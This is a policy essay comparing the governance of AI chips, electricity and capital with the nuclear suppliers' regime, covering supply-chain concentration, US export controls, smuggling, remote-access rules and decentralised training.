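Chip production is highly concentrated. The table gives market shares from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, except for the row on extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms | 74% |
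| Factory equipment | Five firms | 70% |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | All |
| Making the most advanced logic chips | Factories in Taiwan | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nearly all |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, in Taiwan | About 90% |
| AI chips as finished products | Nvidia | About 86% |

Some of these shares, including Taiwan's, come from a 2021 source and may have changed since. High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working AI chip. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Design software scores 2,030, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and advanced packaging about 8,100. TSMC's share accounts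 for nearly all of the packaging score.

Nvidia's share is probably less important for control than TSMC's. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, such as Amazon's Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, but they also rely on TSMC to make them. A new chip designer can enter the market within a few years, but a rival to TSMC would take far longer to build and would still need ASML's machines.

Belfield writes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. If he is right, governments should find it easier to monitor chip production than the trade in inverters and special steels.

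The nuclear half of this comparison is hard to verify. The Sastry paper gives the same numbers, so it is not independent confirmation. Both papers cite *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation* (2019), a 480-page collection edited by James Doyle, without giving a page or chapter. Its chapter on secret procurement networks is by Ian Stewart, the historian of the NSG, who ran a research group called Project Alpha at King's College London from 2010 to 2020 (*Ian Stewart's Publications*, 2023). In October 2016 the group published *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods*, a table estimating how many companies made a selection of these goods in countries outside the NSG.

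The numbers may come from that table, though nothing confirms it. If they do, they exclude every manufacturer in the NSG's own member countries, such as Germany, Japan and the United States, and cover only some of the goods on the list. The worldwide totals would then be higher than Belfield thinks, and the contrast with chips would be even greater. Belfield also cites the Sastry paper for the claim that "many" steps in the chip supply chain have only a single company, but the paper says "some".

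Even if the numbers are right, they compare unlike things. An inverter is one of many parts in a centrifuge, and an engineer who can't buy one can often adapt a different one. It makes more sense to compare leading chip factories with enrichment plants. Acton counted 14 states that enriched uranium in about 2016, whereas nearly all the most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

Chip factories are also much harder to hide than centrifuge plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 factories necessary for AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can currently build a secret one for frontier chips, because such factories are too large and complex. Kemp argued against nuclear export controls on the grounds that most states could make a simple centrifuge domestically. That argument doesn't apply to AI chips, because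 almost no state could make a competitive one domestically. In this respect, chips are easier to control than the equipment the NSG has been trying to control since the 1970s.

China is the main exception, and it can build chip factories openly because no agreement forbids it. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, its manufacturers use older lithography equipment, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That would be too few to meet Chinese demand. By August 2026, however, domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Market share is a poor measure of quality where the best foreign chips are mostly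 unavailable, but steady orders give Chinese manufacturers money and practice.

Nuclear suppliers once had a similar advantage. When the NSG formed in 1975, its seven founders included nearly all the states that could build nuclear weapons from scratch, as the Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes. Other countries later acquired that ability. Belfield expects the chip supply chain to stay concentrated for the foreseeable future because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build. He is probably right about most countries, but China may be an exception because it has the money, the engineers and, since the controls began, a pressing reason to try to build its own.

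### The American control list

The United States introduced broad export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. Much like a nuclear supplier list, the controls set technical thresholds for finished goods and also list the parts and machines needed to make those goods.

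The main threshold is based on total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if it scores 4,800 or more. Some lower-scoring chips also need a licence if they have high performance for their area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

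Nvidia designed chips to stay under the threshold, much as manufacturers do when they limit inverters to 599 hertz. The first version of the rule applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 with slower connections. When the government dropped that condition in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rule.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Treatment of sales to China |
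|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again three months later |
| H100 | About 15,800 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H200 (an H100 with more memory) | About 15,800 | US government agreed to sales in December 2025; Nvidia stopped them in November 2026 |

The H20 also showed a weakness in judging chips by processing speed alone. Its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is good at running trained models, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The United States has controlled high-bandwidth memory as a separate item since December 2024. A Chinese factory that can make the processor still needs that memory to complete an AI chip.

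Controls on chipmaking tools add an earlier layer, like the NSG's controls on the machines that make centrifuge parts. The American rules require licences for equipment and services that would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. The United States needs other supplier countries' help, because ASML is Dutch and several important toolmakers are Japanese. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of further types of equipment after American pressure.

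A separate rule covers factories that make chips to other companies' designs. It followed the discovery that Huawei's AI chips contained processors TSMC had made for another Chinese company. Since January 2025 a factory has had to presume that any advanced logic chip above a certain size or complexity is a controlled AI chip, unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026 the government narrowed the ways a factory can rebut that presumption, according to a law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the NSG's catch-all rule, by contrast, an unlisted good needs no licence unless someone has grounds to suspect the buyer.

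### Who decides, and against whom

Belfield counts the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries that matter, and the other four are all American allies or partners. Agreement among five governments should be easier to reach than consensus among the NSG's 48. The four have mostly followed the American lead so far, partly because they share American concern about China and partly because they have little choice. American law also requires licences for many chips made abroad with American technology or software, so Washington can block a sale from Taiwan to a third country.

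This makes American policy decisive, and it has changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered some model weights. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration also halted exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed that decision within three months.

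Under an arrangement between President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, Nvidia's H200 chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). By July 2026 more Chinese companies had American licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Kessler told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

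Part of the reason was that China had itself restricted imports. In August it approved the first deliveries case by case, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. James reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That many chips could support three simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. A state that wanted a bomb would be unlikely to refuse enriched uranium. China's reluctance suggests that its government expects to manage with domestic chips or considers dependence on an American supplier the greater risk.

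American officials were also divided. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to the news site The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Some approvals went through over the objections of other agencies (Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026)). On 17 November, days after Huang stepped down, the acting chief executive Colette Kress announced that Nvidia would stop selling H200s in China, even though the American government still permitted the sales (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

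Like the NSG, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a precedent for supplier controls. It coordinated the Western embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc and China. The United States and its allies created it in 1949 without a treaty, and it grew to 17 members, made up of all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use goods, and closed in 1994 after the Cold War ended.

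| | NSG | CoCom | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the list | 48 governments by consensus | Up to 17 governments by consensus | The United States, with some allies adding rules of their own |
| Who approves a sale | The exporter's government, after consulting any member that has refused it | The exporter's government, with every member able to veto exceptions for sensitive goods | The United States, including for many goods made abroad |
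| Target | Forbidden uses in any country | The Soviet bloc and China | Mainly Chinese companies, wherever they operate |
| How a buyer earns access | Safeguards, promises about use and a good record | Political change, in a few late cases | A licence, with no published standard that would guarantee one |

The chip controls are closer to CoCom than to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) name forbidden activities, such as making a nuclear explosive or running an uninspected fuel plant, rather than particular countries. In practice members favor friendly states, as India's exemption showed, but a state without nuclear weapons can still learn what it must do to buy a reactor. Morrison Foerster describes the purpose of the chip controls as limiting the computing power available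 to companies headquartered in China, for civilian as well as military models. Such a company can't qualify by promising to train only harmless models.

CoCom also had trouble keeping its members united. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Both companies misdescribed the goods to their governments, and the sales became public only in 1987. In its last years, CoCom relaxed its rules for Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia as they turned away from Moscow and set up their own export controls.

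An embargo on a rival can work for a time, but it gives the target a strong incentive to develop a separate supply and none to cooperate. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would move chip controls towards the nuclear model by letting any state that met agreed safety standards buy advanced chips, though he expects China would probably stay out at first.

### Keeping track of chips after the sale

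Governments have few ways to follow a chip once it has left the factory. An AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars and is small enough to carry in a suitcase. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s and one developer held them, it could perform four training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Many buyers shared the chips, which makes a single very large run harder. Still, Belfield's judgement in 2024 that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant" now looks too optimistic.

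Chip smugglers use methods similar to those of Khan's buyers. On 8 December 2025 the US Department of Justice said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The network's workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. On the same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China.

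Small thefts matter less for chips than for plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, whereas 100 AI chips make a useful computer but are far too few for a frontier training run. A chip regime could therefore tolerate many small thefts and concentrate on large collections of chips, which are easier to find. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so officials could also ignore almost the entire chip market.

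Companies can also use chips without possessing them. A company in Beijing can rent a data centre in Malaysia, send its instructions over the internet and download the finished model. The closest nuclear parallel is an enrichment company that processes a foreign customer's uranium for a fee. Unlike model weights, which cross the border as data, the enriched uranium has to be shipped to the customer in steel cylinders that customs officers and inspectors can check.

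The American government closed part of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to stop foreign data centres from offering a way round the restrictions on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau issued the rule but says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

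An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster explains that computing counts as significant above a total processing performance of 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, and low enough to affect much ordinary business.

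The rule also applies to later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers can't start serving a Chinese company above the limit without a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't cover memory sold separately. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

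The same package requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Khan's network made centrifuge parts in Malaysia because supplier controls did not cover the country. Washington is now trying to extend chip controls to such countries unilaterally instead of persuading them to join a suppliers' group.

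Enforcement will depend on what exporters and data centres know about their customers, which was also the weak point of the nuclear catch-all rule. A Chinese developer could rent computing power through a front company headquartered elsewhere. It could also rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, which would be more useful for experiments than for one very large training run. Some researchers propose chip registries and location checks so that governments would not have to rely on paperwork.

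### The objection that AI has no excludable input

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the most direct case against treating chips like fissile material. The article describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and argues that a cartel works only if its members control an excludable input, meaning one that nobody else can obtain without them. According to the article, plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable, but no input to AI is.

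The article considers chips the closest candidate for the role of fissile material but rejects them for three reasons. Smugglers already move advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale. The dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, and slightly less advanced know-how is already spreading quickly. Finally, better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware, so building the best models may not require high-end chips for long.

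All three points have some force, but they set a standard that the nuclear regime does not meet either. Uranium ore is common, although the article contrasts AI with a technology that "depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Fissile material is scarce only because it is hard to make. That scarcity is also industrial, and it too has eroded as centrifuges have spread. Governments kept the controls because delaying and exposing weapons programs was still worthwhile.

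Sastry and colleagues also argue that chips are easier to withhold than the other inputs to AI, a more limited claim than the one AI Frontiers attacks.

AI Frontiers makes a stronger argument about the value of a delay. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, so a company with a model 90 percent as good as the leader's still has a product. If freely available models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, a country can get most of what it wants without the best chips.

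The strength of this objection depends on which danger the controls are meant to prevent. Chip controls are a poor way to stop a rival from using AI in its army or economy, because second-best models are good enough for that. They are better suited to a danger that appears only at the frontier, such as a new model that could do serious harm before anyone had prepared for it. AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give the country imposing them some time before competitors catch up. A country with no chip industry might need decades to catch up, but China already makes AI chips in quantity and is likely to need much less time.

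## What controls on electricity and capital could add

A frontier training run needs chips, electricity and money, so governments that can no longer control chips could try to control the other two instead. They could also control all three at once, as the nuclear regime does with materials, plants and machine parts. The effect of the extra controls would depend on how the inputs combine.

### Caps on several inputs

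Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips that draw 1.5 kilowatts each, or 150 megawatts in total. Every chip needs power, so if both are capped, the cap reached first limits the size of the run. A power cap of 300 megawatts would have no effect, because the developer uses only half that much. A cap of 50,000 chips would halve the run, with or without the power cap.

A cap that doesn't constrain a developer today can do so later. Epoch AI projects that the power demand of the largest training runs will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. At that rate, a developer that uses half its power allowance would reach the limit in 8 to 11 months.

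Better chips, by contrast, loosen caps, though not all equally. The table shows how much computing a developer could run under a cap of 50,000 chips, a cap of 75 megawatts, or both. The unit is the computing power of one original chip.

| Chip the developer can buy | 50,000 chips | 75 megawatts | Both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chip | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Same speed, half the power | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
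| Twice the speed, twice the power | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Twice the speed, same power | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A second cap therefore helps when chips become faster by using more power, or when they use less power at the same speed, but not when they become faster without using more power, which is what chip designers aim for. Counting chips is especially crude, because each Nvidia processor at Colossus 2 does about four times as much computing as one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, yet both would count as one chip. Officials could instead cap total processing performance, the measure used in the American export rules. Faster or more efficient chips would not weaken that cap, although better algorithms still would.

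### Several chances of detection

Layers of detection combine differently, because a second check can catch what the first one missed. If three independent checks each catch half of all violations, together they catch 87.5 percent, since only 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, escape all three.

Much of this gain disappears if the checks share a blind spot. Suppose 40 percent of violations happen where none of the checks can find them, perhaps in a country that admits no inspectors. Each check could still catch half of all violations by catching five-sixths of the findable ones. The three together would then catch nearly all the findable violations, but only about 60 percent of the total.

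Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991 sat in such a blind spot, because inspectors, supplier governments and intelligence agencies were all looking elsewhere.

Different businesses keep the records of chip sales, grid connections and bank loans, so these records would give fairly independent checks on a private company that wanted to hide a training run from its own government. They would be much less independent if the government itself wanted to hide the run, because it could order the utility and the bank to keep quiet along with the developer.

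Each new check also brings false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent sites, about 14 percent of innocent sites will face an investigation.

### What the nuclear regime's outer layers protected

According to *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013), almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous half-century depended on foreign supplies to an important degree. Goods for centrifuges dominate the smuggling cases. Kemp disputes that the buyers needed imports, and this evidence doesn't prove that they did. But controls on equipment still made it slower and riskier to produce fissile material, and they gave investigators a trail of orders and payments to follow.

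These controls could not have replaced the control on fissile material. A state that could buy highly enriched uranium openly would not order centrifuge parts, so controlling those parts would neither delay nor expose it.

Electricity would have been an even worse substitute, although it might have looked promising in 1945 because diffusion plants used so much of it. Enriching one significant quantity of uranium to 93 percent takes about 5,400 separative work units. To do this in a year, a diffusion plant would need an average of about 1.5 megawatts, at the rate given earlier. A modern centrifuge plant would need between 30 and 95 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. Rationing electricity would therefore have stopped working once centrifuges spread, whereas inspectors could still have measured uranium.

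### Electricity as a decisive input

Chips cannot run without electricity, so electricity meets the first condition for a decisive input. It also has no substitute, but it comes from so many sources that nobody can withhold it from a country. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) summarises forecasts by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the IAEA. By 2030, natural gas is likely to supply around 60 percent of the electricity for large data centres in the United States. Coal is likely to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and renewable sources about 70 percent for data centres in the European Union.

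Electricity is not hard to make either. A site that draws one gigawatt all year, about as much as the computing hardware at New Carlisle can draw, uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity. The gigawatt site would use less than 0.03 percent. Dozens of countries generate many times as much electricity as the site would use, but only a few have a factory that can make competitive AI chips.

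The power a training run needs can vary, because some chips use less than others for the same computing and a developer willing to wait can run fewer chips for longer.

Developers lack very large supplies of electricity that are available soon at a single site. In the United States, requests for a grid connection above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants and storage as well as data centres, are waiting in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection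 rules could admit up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. Much of the shortage therefore results from procedure, and a government that wants more data centres can relieve it.

Developers can also generate their own power. The IEA found from satellite images that work has begun on about a fifth of the on-site gas projects that American data-centre developers are pursuing. On-site generation is expensive, because a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand. It may also be slow, since orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025 and manufacturers can't keep up. The IEA still expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

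Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most large gas turbines, which could make turbines easier to control than electricity itself. But a country refused turbines could burn coal or build solar farms with batteries. Cities and factories need turbines too, so a rule strict enough to stop data centres would also cause blackouts for people who have nothing to do with AI.

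### Large sites and their permits

Electricity does much better on the last condition, that inspectors can detect and count the input. A large data centre needs land, a substation, transformers, cooling equipment and building permits, and it takes years to build. Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment, though sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find.

There are few large sites to watch. The IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of about 540 megawatts each (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States and will together need 9.1 gigawatts for their computing hardware, including 2.3 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The list includes only projects already under construction.

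Governments already attach conditions to power for particular kinds of computing. The utility Hydro-Québec has a separate category for customers who devote at least 50 kilowatts to cryptocurrency mining, and can charge them differently if they misdescribed their business when they applied. Singapore allocates new data-centre capacity by competition, and Ireland requires new data centres to provide new generating capacity. None of these rules concerns dangerous AI, but an official who can ask whether a customer mines cryptocurrency could also ask whether it plans a frontier training run, and could make a grid connection depend on meeting safety rules.

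A government can control the electricity supply only within its own territory. The United States can delay a substation that an American company needs, but it can't deny electricity to a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, can refuse a sale to another country. A control on electricity would therefore restrain the adopting country's own companies, and a government worried about foreign competitors has little reason to go first.

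### The ballot measures of November 2026

Local communities in the United States have begun to restrict sites that use a lot of electricity, for their own reasons. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local ballot measures on data centres and backed a restriction or a ban in all but one contest (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others in the state banned data centres outright.

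A limit of 25 megawatts is severe by the industry's standards. New Carlisle has about 40 times as much power for its computing hardware. The limit would prevent another data centre like Colossus, but it would still allow some training runs of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold several governments have used for extra scrutiny. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 25 megawatts would run about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of that size in about 100 days at the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier. If the limit also had to cover cooling and other overheads, the run would take four to five months.

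Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The voters weren't trying to limit AI capabilities. A developer can meet their objections by paying for grid upgrades and using cleaner power, or it can build in the next county, and then train the same model. If enough places pass similar measures, large American sites will become slower and more expensive to build, but the effect on dangerous training would be incidental, and voters would have no reason to preserve it.

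### Training across several sites

Developers can also avoid a local shortage by dividing one training run between several data centres. Epoch AI's study of decentralised training describes a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million processors, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days.

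In data parallelism, each site keeps a copy of the model and works through its own share of a batch of data. It calculates how the weights should change, exchanges the result with the other sites, and applies the combined change before starting the next batch. Expensive chips may sit idle if the exchange takes too long.

In Epoch AI's design, the model learns from 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million batches, so each can take at most 4.8 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. A signal crosses the length of the network in 24 milliseconds. The whole exchange of changes to the model's 72 trillion weights would take about 220 milliseconds on a connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if computing stopped during each exchange, the run would take at most 5 percent longer.

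The network would cost about $410 million, a small sum compared with some $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of processors. Permits and engineering would be a bigger problem than the network's cost, so Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get the power.

Nobody has published a run on this scale, but companies have tested the technique on smaller ones. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion of contracts with fibre companies to link its data centres.

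Splitting a training run across sites seriously weakens any limit that applies to one site or one regional grid. It weakens a national limit much less, because 23 sites of at least 300 megawatts would all be visible from space and need permits. Smaller sites are harder to detect and limit. A 150-megawatt run could use six sites of 25 megawatts, each within the limit the four Ohio towns chose and below the size that Epoch AI can reliably find. A power cap would therefore have to apply to the combined power of all the sites a developer links together. The American chip rule of November 2026 already counts computing this way when several data centres operate as a unit.

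Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish such runs, in which a company links its own data centres, from decentralised training, in which many separate participants contribute computers. Newer training algorithms have cut the necessary communication a thousandfold or more, which makes both easier. Decentralised training over the internet would be the greater problem for a power cap, because no single site would stand out. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI finds that such runs are growing about 20-fold a year but thinks they are unlikely to reach frontier amounts of computing this decade.

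### Controls on proliferation financing

Financial controls have a longer history in nuclear nonproliferation than controls on electricity. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to control sensitive exports and to prohibit the financing of attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control funds and services that support exports that would contribute to proliferation.

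The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives banks and their regulators more specific duties. Since 2012 its standards have required countries to freeze without delay the assets of people and organisations named in the Security Council's proliferation sanctions, which have mainly concerned Iran and North Korea. Since 2020 countries and banks have also had to assess the risk that someone will use them to evade these sanctions. The standards are not a treaty, and the FATF enforces them mainly by publicly listing countries that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere suspicious of payments from those countries.

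A bank sees much less than an export licensing officer. For an ordinary transfer, it sees two names and an amount, and checks the names against a sanctions list. If it finances the trade, it also sees an invoice, which may list the goods only as "machine parts". Albright and colleagues describe smuggling networks in which a state's purchasing agency hires a domestic front company, which hires a broker abroad, who places the order through complex payment schemes. The bank at the far end may not know that it is part of the network.

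Financial pressure disrupted North Korea's banking but didn't stop it from testing a nuclear weapon. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for the country. The authorities in Macau froze about $25 million, and banks elsewhere cut off North Korean customers because they feared American penalties. North Korea boycotted talks on its weapons programme in protest. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, while the accounts were still frozen, and recovered the money in 2007. It has since found other sources of money. The FBI held North Korean hackers responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, about 60 times the sum frozen in Macau.

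Financial controls are weak mainly because a bomb is cheap for a government. The frozen $25 million was slightly more than Kemp's lowest estimate of the cost of a small centrifuge plant. The controls slow purchases and leave evidence, but no state has had to give up a bomb simply because it could not raise the money.

### Who can pay for a frontier run

Controls on capital are more promising for AI than for enrichment in one respect, because Colossus 2 cost well over a thousand times as much as Kemp's small centrifuge plant. Belfield expected in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, possible by 2030, would require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He argued that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise this much, so regulators would have to deal with only 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies and their partners.

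The big companies have plenty of money of their own. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. That would be at least $700 billion, enough for about 20 sites like Colossus 2. Five companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production.

Smaller developers can find a rich partner or rent a cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as start-ups and relied on larger technology companies to build their data centres. If the owner of Colossus 2 spread its $35.8 billion cost evenly over four years, 90 days would account for about $2.2 billion. A renter would also have to pay for electricity, staff and the owner's profit, but many more companies could afford that than could afford to build the site. The need for capital is therefore a much higher barrier to owning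 one of the largest clusters than to using one once.

Since January 2025, the US Treasury's outbound-investment rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop models with more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or 10²⁴ if the model learns mainly from biological sequence data. Americans must report investments in developers of some smaller models. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the main limit, so any Chinese developer near the frontier should be above it.

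These rules cut Chinese companies off from American investors and their advice and contacts, but the companies can still raise money. Americans can buy shares that trade on a stock exchange, and investors from other countries can invest as their own governments allow. China also has its own capital. In 2024 its government set up the third round of a fund for the chip industry with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than Colossus 2 cost. The governments that made inverters had trouble agreeing on rules in the NSG, and an effective capital cartel would need nearly every government with large savings to agree.

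### Dependence on investors

Markets can restrict capital without government action. Data-centre investment has grown too large for companies to fund from their own resources, and the IEA warns that the pace of construction now depends on market sentiment and financing conditions. If investors expected lower returns from data centres and AI, companies would find it harder to raise money and would build less.

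A long market slump could limit training runs more than any current rule does. But it would be a poor safety control, because falling share prices would not single out careless developers. Companies that depend on loans and new investors would have to cut back first, while governments and companies with profitable businesses could continue. A slump would also take time to limit training, because builders have already started on the largest sites due in 2027 and 2028.

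A shortage of capital might make computing cheaper for the companies that survive it. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, buyers acquired fibre-optic networks for a small fraction of what they had cost. A data centre whose owner goes bankrupt still has its chips and its grid connection, and the next owner could use both to train a model.

Lenders could help in a smaller way. A loan of several billion dollars takes months to negotiate and produces many documents, usually before the chips arrive. A government could require lenders to report large data-centre loans, or to make compliance with safety rules a condition of the loan. This would add a check on companies that borrow, but not on those that pay from their own profits.

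### If chips stopped being the binding constraint

Some observers, such as Morales, think power grids have already overtaken AI chips as the main bottleneck. The IEA describes shortages of grid connections, turbines and capital, but also of high-bandwidth memory, which it expects to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. The most important shortage probably differs between companies.

Even if power replaces chips as the scarcest input, chip controls can still limit scaling as long as a few governments control the chip supply and set the cap low enough. The company described earlier ordered a million H100-equivalents, but its 600-megawatt connection can run only about 700,000 of them. A cap on its chips would shrink its cluster only if it were below that number.

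Chip controls would fail if many countries learned to make good chips, or if China learned to make enough for itself and its customers. Electricity could still limit the size of a cluster, but each government would control only its own supply. Power shortages also vary by country. Epoch AI notes that China, India and the European Union have built high-capacity direct-current transmission lines, some of which carry more than 10 gigawatts, while the largest American corridors carry 6 or 7 over long distances. A power shortage would be a strange basis for a US-led regime, since it could hold back American companies more than their Chinese competitors.

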